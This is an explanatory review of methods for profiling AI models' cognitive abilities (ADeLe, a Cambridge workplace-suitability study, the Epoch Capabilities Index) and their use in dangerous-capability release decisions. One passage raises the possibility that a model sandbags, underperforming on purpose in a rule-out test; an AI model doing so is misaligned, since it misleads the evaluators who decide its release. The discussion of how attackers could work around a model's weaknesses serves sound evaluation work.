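Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size. Models that reason at length before answering were clearly better at quantitative and logical reasoning, at picking out relevant information and, more surprisingly, at understanding other minds. Even the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model showed these gains. In both the Llama and DeepSeek families, abilities rose little between the second-largest and the largest model.

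One of the DeepSeek models, with 14 billion parameters, shows how profiles can explain results that seem to conflict. Its abilities in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning were 4.5, 4.3 and 4.2. Its accuracy on four benchmarks that are all supposed to test reasoning varied enormously:

| Benchmark | What its questions require | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Little reasoning (typically levels 0 to 2) | 90.5% |
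| OlymMATH Easy | Quantitative and logical reasoning mostly around level 3 | 61.8% |
| GPQA | Less reasoning than OlymMATH Easy, but much scientific knowledge | 59.1% |
| OlymMATH Hard | Reasoning mostly at level 4, sometimes 5 | 13.3% |

Someone who saw only the first result might conclude that the model can reason, though the last result alone could suggest the opposite. The drop from 62% to 13% is large because the difficulty of the harder questions is close to the model's ability, where the curve is steepest.

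But 13% is also lower than you would expect from the reasoning scores. The model's abilities are above 4, so it should solve more than half of the questions at level 4. It probably falls short because Olympiad questions have several high demands at once, and each adds a chance of failure. An assessor who compares one ability with one demand at a time will therefore tend to overestimate the model, which is safer than underestimating it when the task is dangerous.

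### Benchmarks that measure something else

The same ratings show what a benchmark tests. A benchmark's demand profile is the distribution of its questions over the levels of each scale. A good test of logical reasoning would include both easy and hard reasoning questions while requiring little else. Zhou and colleagues turned this into two criteria. On the scale that a benchmark is meant to measure, its questions should have an average level of at least 2 and a standard deviation of at least 1. On every other scale, the average should be below 2.

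None of the 20 benchmarks did well on both. MedCalcBench is supposed to test medical calculation, but its questions had a high enough average and a wide enough range only on the attention scale, because the model has to find details in a long text. A set of civil-service exam questions was meant to test logical reasoning, but the questions varied mainly in how much knowledge of applied and social science they required. Six benchmarks didn't have enough range on any scale.

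When a benchmark covers a narrow range of demand levels, a high score is limited evidence of a model's ability. Zhou and colleagues found that most questions in MATH500, a popular set of mathematics problems, require reasoning at levels 2 and 3. A model that solves nearly all of them has shown mid-level reasoning, but its score gives almost no information about whether it can reason at level 5.

Unwanted demands are a bigger problem for rule-out tests because they can lower a score. The researchers give the example of an exercise with ten simple additions that counts as correct only if all ten are. A model that gets each sum right 95% of the time would pass only about 60% of the time if its errors are independent, although the arithmetic is no harder than in a single sum. Another case is RIMO, a set of Olympiad problems in two versions, one with numerical answers and one with proofs. Its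 creators attributed the lower scores on proofs to weak mathematical reasoning, but the proofs also required much more writing skill and were graded differently.

A developer could run the same check on its own tests for dangerous capabilities. If a biology test requires careful reading of very long documents, a low score may reflect poor attention, and an attacker could get around that by splitting the documents. Zhou and colleagues also criticize safety evaluators for often talking about levels of capability without defining or scaling them.

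### The ceiling set by the hardest questions

The battery contains very few good questions at level 5 or above, and the top category covers everything from 5 upwards. Some of the best models' abilities are still estimated at above 5, because the fitted curve continues past the last data point. To extend the curve, the researchers assume that success falls to zero at an imaginary level 20, which they consider plausible.

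A second invented model shows how uncertain such estimates are. It succeeds on 99, 97, 94, 88 and 78% of questions at levels 1 to 5. A logistic curve through these results reaches 50% at about level 6.5, although the model has not attempted any questions at level 6. If it had succeeded on 85% of the level 5 questions instead of 78%, the estimate would have been about 7. The results show only that its ability is above 5.

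Low scores don't have this problem, because evaluators have seen a model with an ability of 3 succeed on easier questions and fail on harder ones. A strong model's profile therefore shows its weaknesses more precisely than its strengths. This matters for release decisions because, if a dangerous task requires expert knowledge at level 6, the battery can't show whether a model at the top of the scale has enough of it. Zhou and colleagues accept that the scales need higher levels, and want to add them without changing the existing ones. The main difficulty will be writing and checking questions that almost nobody can answer.

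### How well the predictions held up

The researchers trained one predictor for each model, using that model's right and wrong answers. Each predictor is a random forest, which combines many decision trees. It receives only a question's 18 demand levels and unguessability, not the question's text.

They measured the predictor's discrimination and calibration error. Discrimination (AUROC) is the chance that the predictor gives a higher probability of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Calibration error is the average difference between predicted and actual success rates. If a well-calibrated predictor gives each question in a group a 70% chance of success, the model solves about 70% of them.

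The researchers tested the predictor in three increasingly difficult ways, holding back questions, then entire tasks, then entire benchmarks. The table gives average discrimination over the 15 models, weighted by their accuracy, for this predictor and three simpler ones from the supplement.

| Information the predictor uses | New questions | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 demands and unguessability | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
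| The six most informative of these | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Only atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| One overall difficulty rating from GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The full ADeLe predictor had a calibration error of 0.01 on new questions, 0.02 on new tasks and 0.04 on new benchmarks. A Llama model trained to predict success from the question text matched its discrimination on new questions, but had a calibration error of 0.04, and its discrimination fell to 0.79 on new tasks. The discrimination of a third predictor, which used averaged word representations, fell to 0.74. Both lost much more than the ADeLe predictor on new benchmarks.

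These are good results for such a simple predictor, but they support a broad profile less strongly than they first appear. On new benchmarks, 18 scales were only 0.05 better than a single difficulty rating and about 0.01 better than the best six measures. Zhou and colleagues reply that evaluators can't know in advance which six to keep. For example, logical reasoning was the second most informative measure for the Llama models but wasn't among the top ten for the DeepSeek models. That is a fair reason to measure broadly when a new kind of model appears, even if most scales turn out to add little.

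Predictions are also less reliable for strong models than the averages suggest. When the researchers repeated the work with DeepSeek-V3 instead of GPT-4o as the rater, discrimination for GPT-4o's answers was 0.88 on new questions and 0.80 on new benchmarks. For o1, the most accurate model in the study, it fell from 0.84 to 0.67. The researchers attribute this to a shortage of questions hard enough to challenge such models. Developers are usually deciding whether to release their strongest models, so the figure for o1 is probably a better guide than the average.

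Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary by one of the institutions behind the study, gives a prediction accuracy of about 88% for models such as GPT-4o. This appears to be the discrimination of 0.88 in the *Nature* paper, which is not the share of predictions that were right.

The researchers also tried predicting success from the ability profile alone, without training a predictor. On each scale, they subtracted the demand from the ability and converted the difference into a chance of success. They then combined these chances using the generalised mean, the formula Fourati applied to AGI scores. Discrimination averaged 0.74 with the geometric mean, 0.76 with an exponent of 0.25, and 0.74 with the ordinary average. The differences are small, but they suggest that strengths partly compensate for weaknesses on these questions, and do so less than in an ordinary average. A real attack with a bottleneck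 might require a quite different exponent.

### Objections to the method

The most obvious worry is that a language model rates the questions. Humans checked only 50 questions per scale, and these raters were co-authors. GPT-4o was also both a rater and one of the 15 models under study, and it was the most predictable of them. Zhou and colleagues answer this objection fairly well. With DeepSeek-V3 as the rater, average discrimination was almost unchanged and GPT-4o was still the most predictable model. On average, GPT-4o's disagreements with the human raters also had little relation to its own failures.

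Individual ratings can still be badly wrong. The human raters decided that a question about the results of fertilisation required no knowledge of applied science, while GPT-4o rated it at level 4. The researchers found no cases in which GPT-4o rated a question at least two levels below the human consensus, so its large errors seem to be overestimates. If a rater overstates the demands of a dangerous task, the assessment will underestimate the tested model's chance of success.

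The choice of scales is also open to question. The researchers drew them from research on human psychology, animals and AI, and they keep two scales separate whenever they can imagine tasks that require one ability and not the other. But some scales overlap heavily in the battery. Ratings for abstraction and learning correlated above 0.8 with those for metacognition and logical reasoning. Models also did not fail more often on questions with higher spatial reasoning demands, even when spatial reasoning was the dominant demand. The researchers attribute this to a lack of suitable questions, and keep the scale because it may matter for future models. Keeping it is reasonable, but a low score for spatial reasoning shouldn't carry much weight for now.

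The link to the human population is even weaker. Zhou and colleagues illustrate the scales with the Sally–Anne test, in which Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the test-taker has to say where Sally will look. They suggest that this might require level 4 in understanding other minds. By their rule of thumb, only one person in 1,000 would get it right, yet most schoolchildren do. They acknowledge that they still have to calibrate the levels properly. Until they do, level 4 in one ability may not be comparable with level 4 in another.

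Finally, the models tested are old. The study used the December 2024 version of o1 with its reasoning effort set to low, so its profile probably understates what it could do. Microsoft mentions GPT-5 as another model with gains in reasoning but gives no scores for it. The researchers respond that the scales don't depend on the models, so anyone can profile a new one, and they offer a reduced battery of 6,179 questions to lower the cost. However, the reduced battery doesn't raise the ceiling on the abilities it can measure. Contamination is a further risk because the questions come from public benchmarks. The atypicality scale can help explain why models often succeed on a familiar question, but it can't show whether a particular model has memorised the answer.

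### Predicted failure and ruled-out danger

Zhou and colleagues mainly want to make AI more reliable for its users. A company could use the predictions to send each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly, or to a person if no model is likely to succeed. An occasional wrong prediction would mean that a customer gets a bad answer.

A wrong prediction about a dangerous task can do far more harm, and attackers can try repeatedly. Suppose the predictor gives a new model a 5% chance of completing the hardest step of a cyberattack. If attempts are independent and the attacker can tell when one has worked, 50 attempts give a 92% chance of at least one success. The attacker can also supply tools, better prompts or expert help, which the prediction doesn't take into account. The evidence that the predictor is well calibrated comes from exam-style questions, and no benchmark in the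 battery targets cyberattacks or weapons, although one covers chemistry.

A prediction of failure therefore can't replace a rule-out test, but predictions could improve such tests. If the profile suggests that a model has enough ability for a dangerous task, the developer has a reason to test that task first. If the model then fails, the mismatch is a warning that the prompt or harness may be poor, the model may be sandbagging, or the task may require an ability that the rubrics leave out. Without a prediction, the developer might accept the failure as good news. The profile can also help outside testers choose their attacks, and the researchers suggest concentrating on prompts that require a model's weakest abilities.

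Applying ADeLe to safety would require new rubrics and new questions. The current rubrics don't cover images, navigation, or agents that act through tools, and they don't measure propensities. Zhou and colleagues call adding safety demands a promising direction for future work. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) already uses the rubrics in research on measuring propensities. In *recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a co-author of the *Nature* paper argues that extending ADeLe to safety could help evaluators test whether models are aligned and whether developers can control them, but admits to probably being biased in the method's favour.

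GPT-4o returned no usable rating for 0.9% of the questions, sometimes because OpenAI's moderation filters had flagged them, so the researchers dropped those questions. Even ordinary benchmark questions triggered the filters, so evaluators would probably need a rater without them for questions about pathogens or software exploits.

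## Matching a capability profile to a job: the Cambridge study of 2026

ADeLe predicts performance on exam-style questions, but an employer wants to know whether an AI model can do a particular job. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) describes models and jobs in terms of the same mental abilities. The researchers, most of whom work at the University of Cambridge, estimate each model's abilities from its answers to benchmark questions and ask employees which abilities their work requires. They then calculate how well each model suits each work activity.

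The study doesn't cover dangerous capabilities, but it is still useful for release decisions. It gives an explicit formula for how abilities combine, and the significance of a gap in a profile depends heavily on that formula. It also shows how uncertain a profile can be even after almost 20,000 questions.

### From 18 abilities to eight

The researchers started with 18 abilities that most adults share, including several kinds of memory, planning, language and object permanence (knowing that things still exist when out of sight). Like Zhou and colleagues, they wrote a rubric for each ability and had AI models rate how much of it each question requires. GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash each rated every question on a scale from 0 to 5.

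The two raters hardly agreed on two of the abilities. The rank correlation between their ratings was 0.09 for attention and inhibitory control and −0.03 for prospective memory (remembering to do what you had planned). The researchers dropped both. Correlations for the other 16 ranged from 0.38 for mental simulation to 0.81 for theory of mind (reasoning about what other people believe and want).

Prunty and colleagues add that, for every ability they kept, the raters were within one level of each other on at least 74% of questions. This is weak reassurance, because the figures for the two dropped abilities were 79% and 82%. When most questions require similar levels of an ability, two raters can often be within one level of each other without agreeing on which questions are harder. The researchers also relied on earlier work for the claim that AI raters agree with human experts.

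As in ADeLe's battery, hard questions also tend to require many abilities at once, which makes the abilities difficult to tell apart. The researchers therefore merged abilities whose ratings rose and fell together, which left eight:

- semantic memory, meaning memory for facts
- episodic memory, meaning memory for events
- language
- object permanence
- social cognition, which combines theory of mind with perceiving emotions
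- instrumental reasoning, which combines causal reasoning with seeing what an object or person could be useful for
- information integration and control, which combines working memory, mental flexibility, metacognition and pattern recognition
- action planning and simulation, which combines planning, memory for skills, mental simulation and spatial reasoning

Merging abilities makes the estimates more stable, but the average can hide a gap in one of them. The demand for a merged ability is also the average of its parts, so a question that requires level 4 planning and nothing else from that group would count as level 1.

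The final battery has 19,535 questions from 22 benchmarks. No question reaches level 5 on any of the eight abilities, and few reach level 4. Every question requires language, but 97% require it only at level 1 or 2. Only 36% require object permanence.

### Working backwards from answers to abilities

The researchers used measurement layouts to turn the answers into a profile. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method with the example of an AI agent that has to find a reward hidden behind a wall. The agent must understand that the reward still exists (object permanence), remember which wall it is behind, and find a way there. If the agent fails, an evaluator can't tell from that failure alone which ability it lacked. But if it does well on other tasks that require memory and navigation, it probably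 lacks object permanence.

A measurement layout does this reasoning with probabilities. The evaluator specifies which abilities and demands affect the result of each task, and gives a formula for each link. Software then uses the agent's successes and failures to infer a range of plausible values for each ability, with a probability for each value. The evaluator can use the same formulas to predict the agent's results on new tasks.

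Unlike standard item response theory, a measurement layout takes the demands of each question as given, as *Beyond the high score* (2025) also explains. So one agent's answers can in principle be enough to estimate its abilities. Burden and colleagues profiled 68 entrants in a contest for AI agents in a simulated 3D arena, using 69 tasks and two abilities, navigation and vision. They multiplied the chances of success for the two, because an agent that can't see gains nothing from good navigation. Some agents with middling results differed noticeably in their balance of the two abilities.

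### One gap, several predictions

Prunty and colleagues first calculate a margin for each ability that a question requires, which is the model's ability minus the demand. A margin of +2 means that the model is two levels above what the question requires. They then combine the margins into a single number $z$ with a formula called a soft minimum:

$$z = \alpha - \frac{1}{\tau}\ln\left(\frac{e^{-\tau m_1} + e^{-\tau m_2} + \dots + e^{-\tau m_K}}{K}\right)$$

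Here $m_1$ to $m_K$ are the margins on the $K$ abilities that the question requires. The intercept $\alpha$ raises or lowers the chance of success on all questions. The temperature $\tau$ controls how much the weakest ability counts. When $\tau$ is close to 0, the formula gives the ordinary average of the margins, so strengths fully compensate for weaknesses. When $\tau$ is very large, it gives the lowest margin, so only the weakest ability counts. The chance of success is $1/(1+e^{-z})$.

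In an invented example, a question requires language and planning, and the model has a margin of +2 on language and −1 on planning. The intercept is zero. The average margin is 0.5, which gives a 62% chance of success. With $\tau = 1$, the two exponentials are about 0.14 and 2.72, their average is 1.43, and $z$ is −0.36, so the chance is 41%. If only the weakest ability counts, $z$ is −1 and the chance is 27%.

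| | Full compensation | $\tau = 1$ | Weakest ability decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success now | 62% | 41% | 27% |
| If language improves by one level | 73% | 42% | 27% |
| If planning improves by one level | 73% | 64% | 50% |

The model has the same gap in planning in all three columns, but it would usually succeed on one kind of task and fail almost three times in four on another. The table also shows that when the weakest ability determines success, improving it by one level almost doubles the success rate, while improving the strong one has no effect.

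The soft minimum is fairly lenient at $\tau = 1$ when a question requires many abilities, and the average question in the battery requires about six of the eight. If a model has a margin of −1 on one of six required abilities and +2 on the other five, its chance of success is about 64%, compared with 41% if the question requires only two abilities, with margins of −1 and +2.

### Testing the method on invented agents

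Nobody knows the true abilities of a real AI model, so the researchers created 20 synthetic agents with known abilities. They simulated each agent's answers to the battery and checked whether the method could recover the agent's profile from those answers.

They used this test to choose $\tau$. With full compensation, the correlation between true and estimated ability was only 0.61 for information integration and control, 0.67 for language and 0.73 for semantic memory. Almost every question requires these three abilities, so their separate effects are hard to isolate. At $\tau = 1$, the correlations rose to 0.83, 0.90 and 0.92. The correlation for instrumental reasoning fell from 0.89 to 0.76, and it fell further at $\tau = 2$. The researchers chose $\tau = 1$ because it gave the highest correlation for the worst-recovered ability.

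That makes $\tau = 1$ the most convenient setting for estimating abilities with this battery, though it may not best describe how real models succeed and fail.

The tests also revealed a problem with the intercept. Adding one level to all of an agent's abilities and subtracting one from its intercept leaves every prediction unchanged. The method recovered the shape of the profiles (each agent's relative strengths and weaknesses) with a correlation of 0.92, whether the agents shared one intercept or each had its own. But the correlation for an agent's overall level was 0.98 with a shared intercept and only 0.12 with separate ones. The method picked the more suitable of two agents for a job 90% of the time with a shared intercept, but only 53% of the time, barely better than chance, with separate ones.

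The shared intercept makes the levels relative to the other models in the same analysis. Prunty and colleagues warn that adding or removing a model may shift the levels, and they advise against comparing levels from separate analyses. A developer that ran the battery on one new model would therefore learn where it is relatively strong, but very little about how strong it is overall. Capability thresholds concern how strong a model is, so the developer would have to analyse the new model together with older ones whose dangerous capabilities it already knows. Using a shared intercept also means assuming that the models don't differ in other ways that affect every answer. For example, if one model often lost marks for bad formatting, the analysis would probably underestimate its abilities.

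The researchers used the same formula to simulate the answers and to analyse them, so, as they acknowledge, the study shows only that the method can recover profiles when its assumptions are right. Tamano, Hino and Mochihashi (2025), in *Misspecifying Non-Compensatory as Compensatory IRT*, examined what happens when one such assumption is wrong. They considered tests whose questions require two skills at once, but which are analysed as if strength in one skill could make up for weakness in the other. The analysis underestimates the stronger skill of people who are good at one and bad at the other. These people fail questions that their strong skill should let them pass under the compensatory formula, and the software fits these failures partly by lowering its estimate of that skill. If the skill were a dangerous one, the error could make a model look safer than it is.

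### The profiles of six models

The researchers profiled three Google models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and three small OpenAI models (GPT-4o-mini, o4-mini and GPT-5-nano). The models' overall accuracy ranged from 45% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 73% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

In the table below, one unit of ability corresponds to one demand level. The uncertainty is one standard deviation, averaged over the six models. The last column shows how strongly each estimate is tied to that of another ability. A value near 1 means the data can hardly separate the two.

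| Ability | Questions that require it | Average estimate | Lowest and highest model | Uncertainty | Tie to another ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic memory | 99% | 5.6 | 3.0 to 6.3 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Social cognition | 42% | 4.1 | 2.6 to 4.8 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Language | 100% | 4.0 | 2.2 to 5.0 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Information integration and control | 100% | 3.7 | 2.2 to 5.1 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
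| Episodic memory | 50% | 3.2 | 2.7 to 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| Action planning and simulation | 94% | 2.0 | 0.0 to 4.3 | 0.19 | 0.61 |
| Instrumental reasoning | 92% | 1.2 | −0.5 to 2.1 | 0.15 | 0.66 |
| Object permanence | 36% | 0.3 | −0.3 to 1.6 | 0.15 | 0.73 |

On average, the models are strongest in factual memory, social cognition and language, and weakest in planning, instrumental reasoning and object permanence. Prunty and colleagues describe the six profiles as remarkably similar in shape. That is roughly true, but language is the second-highest ability of GPT-4o-mini and only the fifth-highest of GPT-5-nano. The models differ most clearly in planning, where Gemini 3.1 Pro reaches 4.3 and the next-best model only 2.4.

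The estimates for the three weakest abilities are the least uncertain but have the strongest ties to the estimates for other abilities. The uncertainty is probably smaller because, under the soft minimum, weak abilities decide many of the results, while extra strength in a strong ability changes little. The strong ties leave it partly unclear which weak ability is responsible for a failure. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest tie reaches 0.88. By one statistical measure, the eight estimates for a typical model contain only as much information as about five independent ones.

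Too few relevant questions can also make an estimate uncertain. Only half of the battery's questions require episodic memory, mostly at levels 1 and 2. GPT-5-nano's episodic memory estimate is 4.5 with an uncertainty of 0.5, so the plausible range covers about two demand levels.

The estimates depend heavily on the formula, and none of these uncertainties accounts for a mistake in it. The models correctly answered 59% of the questions that require semantic memory and 57% of those that require instrumental reasoning, and the two sets contain mostly the same questions. Yet the estimates for the two abilities are more than four levels apart, because the method calculates them from how success changes as each demand rises.

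Comparing different abilities of one model is also risky because the researchers did not put the rubrics on a common scale. A low number for object permanence could partly reflect a rubric whose levels are further apart. Comparing two models on the same ability is safer.

Even some of those comparisons are surprising. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the least accurate model, has the best score for object permanence (1.6, against 0.3 for Gemini 3.1 Pro), and GPT-4o-mini beats Gemini 3.1 Pro at instrumental reasoning. The models' profiles may really be this jagged, or the software may have attributed failures to the wrong ability. A separate set of questions that require object permanence and almost nothing else would help show which explanation is right.

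### How often the weakest ability decides

Other researchers have looked for bottlenecks in the results of real models. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models with at most 27 billion parameters on 1,040 planning problems of eight types. They compared formulas with one to four underlying abilities, some of which let a strong ability make up for a weak one and some of which had bottlenecks. A formula with two abilities and a bottleneck gave the best balance of accuracy and simplicity. It predicted 86% of unseen results correctly, compared with 85% for a formula with one ability.

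Huang and colleagues call one of these abilities operational reasoning: judging whether an action is possible and what it would change. The other, structural enumeration, is working out whether a goal is reachable and which steps every route to it must include. Larger models and step-by-step reasoning improved operational reasoning but barely affected structural enumeration. In seven of the eight models on which it worked, a harness with files for tracking explored states was no more accurate overall than step-by-step reasoning. Both abilities would probably fall under action planning and simulation in the Cambridge profile, so the profile could not show this difference.

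The comparison with compensation was unfair, however, because the paper's compensatory formula adds a model's two abilities with equal weight on every question. Two abilities that always enter as a sum act like a single ability, so this formula was very unlikely to outperform the one-ability version. A better compensatory formula would let one question depend mostly on operational reasoning and another mostly on structural enumeration. The results are therefore good evidence for two planning abilities, but weaker evidence that neither can make up for the other.

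Zhong et al. (2025), in *Law of the Weakest Link*, found an even stronger effect when they tested 17 language models on tasks that combine skills. Of 58 combined scores, 38 were lower than the scores for both individual skills, and the other 20 were closer to the score for the weaker skill. The soft minimum can't produce a result below the weakest margin, but multiplying the separate chances of success can. In the invented question above, multiplying would give 24% instead of 27%. However, the combined tasks may have been harder, which would lower the scores under any formula.

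A profile estimated from short questions may overestimate performance on a job that takes days, because the Cambridge formula treats each question as a single event. According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, agents that carry out most individual steps correctly often fail the whole task. This may be because they rarely notice and undo an early mistake.

### Scoring a model for a job

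For the other half of the comparison, 539 people filled in a questionnaire about their work. The researchers kept the 410 who finished it, spent at least ten minutes on it and scored at least 50% on a quiz about the abilities. They worked in six job domains:

- warehousing and logistics
- manufacturing, maintenance and repair
- data and programming
- administration and planning
- customer service, marketing and human resources
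- hospitality, sales and client care

Each participant chose the five most important activities in their job from a list of 18 that included checking, researching and managing people. For each activity, they imagined equipping a robot helper, picked the five abilities it would need most and divided 100 points among them. The researchers averaged the points, counting unpicked abilities as zero. Planning, semantic memory, working memory, language and memory for skills received the most points for nearly every activity.

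A model's suitability for an activity is a weighted average of its abilities, with the employees' points as weights. The researchers calculate it as a generalised mean with a default exponent of 0, which is equivalent to an ordinary weighted average on the scale in the table above.

The exponent can change which model scores higher. Suppose an activity depends equally on language and planning. Model A has estimates of 5 and 1, and model B has 3 and 3. B scores 3 with any exponent. A also scores 3 with an exponent of 0, but an exponent of 1 gives more weight to its strength and raises its score to 4.3. An exponent of −1 lowers it to 1.7 by giving more weight to its weakness.

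Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most suitable model for all 18 activities, and Gemini 3 Flash came second. When the researchers varied the exponent from −2 to 2, Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed first for every activity except administration, where it lost first place at the most compensatory setting. On average, about 12 of the 15 pairs of models never changed order. But at the default setting, only about six pairs had clearly separate 95% ranges, so much of the ranking below the top two is uncertain.

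The top two models also had the highest plain accuracy, so an employer looking for the best model would have made the same choice without a profile. The profile added more detail about the four weaker models. GPT-4o-mini came fifth of six on accuracy but led those four on building rapport because of its language and social cognition.

A high rank doesn't mean that a model can do the activity. Gemini 3.1 Pro also ranked first for tool use, which the questionnaire defined as using physical tools or machines and moving objects by hand, and a language model can't do that on its own. The weights record how important an ability is compared with others, but not how much of it the job requires. An employee might give planning 30 points whether the job requires level 2 or level 5. Prunty and colleagues accept that the scores therefore don't show whether a model meets the level a job requires, or how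 likely it is to succeed. They recommend using the scores to choose what to try in a pilot, much as an employer might use an aptitude test before a probationary period.

The weights also depend on what people notice about their own thinking. Object permanence was the models' weakest ability, but it barely lowers their suitability scores because participants rarely chose it, perhaps since they use it without effort. Models may also use different abilities than people do for the same job. The researchers give the example of programming, where people rely on planning and memory for skills, while AI models often succeed by matching patterns. Averaged over the six models, coding ranked only eleventh of the 18 activities for suitability.

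### Using a model in a job and releasing it

An employer deciding whether to use a model in a job knows the tasks involved. It can run a pilot, have someone check the work, and stop if the results are poor. Its main worry is that the model is less capable than the score suggests. A developer deciding whether to release a model doesn't know all the tasks or users in advance, and for dangerous tasks, underestimating the model is a worse mistake than overestimating it.

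Employers and release assessors should therefore make opposite assumptions when they don't know how abilities combine. For the invented question about language and planning, a cautious employer would treat planning as a bottleneck and expect the model to succeed 27% of the time. A cautious release assessor would assume that language ability could compensate for weaker planning, and so expect a success rate of at least 62% until tests of the dangerous task itself showed otherwise.

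Tools make this difference larger. The profiles describe models without extra software, and Prunty and colleagues point out that a program for tracking unseen objects could in effect supply the missing object permanence. An employer can test the combined system before relying on it, but an attacker can add such a program after the developer's tests are over.

Prunty and colleagues also argue that a less capable model with predictable failures can be more useful at work than a more capable one that fails unpredictably, because people can take over where the model is weak. An attacker who knows that a model is bad at planning can likewise do the planning and leave the rest to the model.

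## A general capability index against tests of one dangerous skill

The Cambridge study reduces thousands of answers to eight estimates per model. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, reduces a model's results on many benchmarks to a single number. Other tests examine one dangerous skill in depth, for example by having a model attack a simulated computer network. In spring 2026, evaluators could compare the index with tests of this kind on the same model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

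### One scale for models and benchmarks

Most benchmarks are useful only for a short time. At first nearly every model fails, and later nearly every model passes, so the scores stop showing which model is better. Models from different years may also have no benchmark in common. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, address both problems by placing models and benchmarks on one scale. They collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is only about a fifth of all possible pairs. Their formula for the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

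$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope $\alpha_b$ determines how quickly scores rise with capability. As in item response theory, a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%, but the difficulty is that of a whole benchmark rather than a single question.

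The capabilities in the following table are estimates from the paper, with o1 and GPT-5 at high reasoning effort. Both benchmarks are invented and have a slope of 4.

| Model | Capability | Predicted score at difficulty 2.0 | Predicted score at difficulty 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 17% | 0.4% |
| o1 | 2.28 | 75% | 5% |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 93% | 20% |

The calculation can also be reversed to estimate a model's capability from its score on one benchmark. If a new model takes only the easier benchmark and scores 75%, its capability is about 2.28. If another takes only the harder one and scores 20%, its capability is about 2.65, so the model with the lower percentage is more capable. This comparison depends on other models having taken both benchmarks, because their results show how much harder the second one is.

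Software fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together in a few seconds. The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. For the published index, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one unit in the paper equals about 24 points on the index. The index now combines 41 benchmarks.

Ho and colleagues' formula, which rates each model's capability with a single number, accounted for an average of 81% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. They also compared their capability estimates with time horizons, meaning the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. The estimates accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, while the typical single benchmark accounted for 62%. A general index can therefore help predict a specific skill, at least for the software tasks in that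 comparison.

### What one number discards

Like any overall score, the index does not show where a model is strong or weak. Ho and colleagues found that several Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports a similar pattern for more recent Claude models, although the mathematics scores of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within one point of their general scores.

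The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would make it count about twice as much, although the questions would be the same. The collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and many scores come from tests run with different harnesses. Developers might also train for the benchmarks they advertise. Ho and colleagues looked for this and found that models scored only 0.12 units higher on those benchmarks than on others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

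A model's index score can also change when new data is added, even if nobody has retested the model, because Epoch AI fits all models and benchmarks together. A developer or regulator that wrote a fixed index value into a rule would have to specify which edition of the index to use.

### How much one factor explains

Ren et al. (2024) found in *Safetywashing* that scores on many benchmarks presented as safety tests rose with models' general capabilities and training compute. A developer could therefore present an ordinary gain in capability as progress in safety.

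Later work has also found a strong general factor and has described the remaining variation in more detail. Ho and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Greg Burnham, using largely the same data as theirs, in which two components explained most of the variation. The first was roughly general capability. Burnham called the second "Claudiness", meaning strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics.

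Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, compared the scores of 34 models from ten companies on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The correlation was 0.72, so the coding scores account for only about half of the variation in the science scores (r² = 0.52). Predicting a model's science score from its coding score would need a margin of about 16 percentage points either way. For nine models that also had scores on a harder exam, a single component explained about 82% of the variation in all three benchmarks, but this sample is very small.

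Models from the same company can differ in how far their science scores fall from what their coding scores predict. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 13 points lower in science than predicted, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 3 points higher. Amin describes this as a turn towards coding followed by a recovery, but Opus came out twelve days before Sonnet, so the recovery can't have followed the turn. Amin's paper also explains the differences with analogies from physics, which are much more speculative than its correlations.

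A general factor also looks strongest in a sample that includes both weak and strong models. The five best coding models in Amin's data had coding scores within 1.3 points of each other, but their science scores spanned 9.1 points. A developer releasing a new model will mostly compare it with close rivals like these, and the general factor explains much less of the difference between them.

### Claude Mythos Preview on two indices

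Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave access only to selected organisations. There seems to be no general score from Epoch AI to show how the model compares with the wider trend. According to a passage quoted in Benjamin Todd's newsletter, Epoch had not released an official score, and outside analysts believed the model was on trend. Epoch AI's list of April releases has no entry for it either.

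The nearest substitute for Mythos Preview is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June, the same day as Mythos 5. Its general score was 162.5, with a 90% range of 159.3 to 165.8. The best general scores have risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a line starting from o1-mini's score that month reaches 161 by 9 June, so Fable 5 was very close to the trend. This is only indirect evidence about Mythos Preview, and Anthropic's own version of the index showed a jump.

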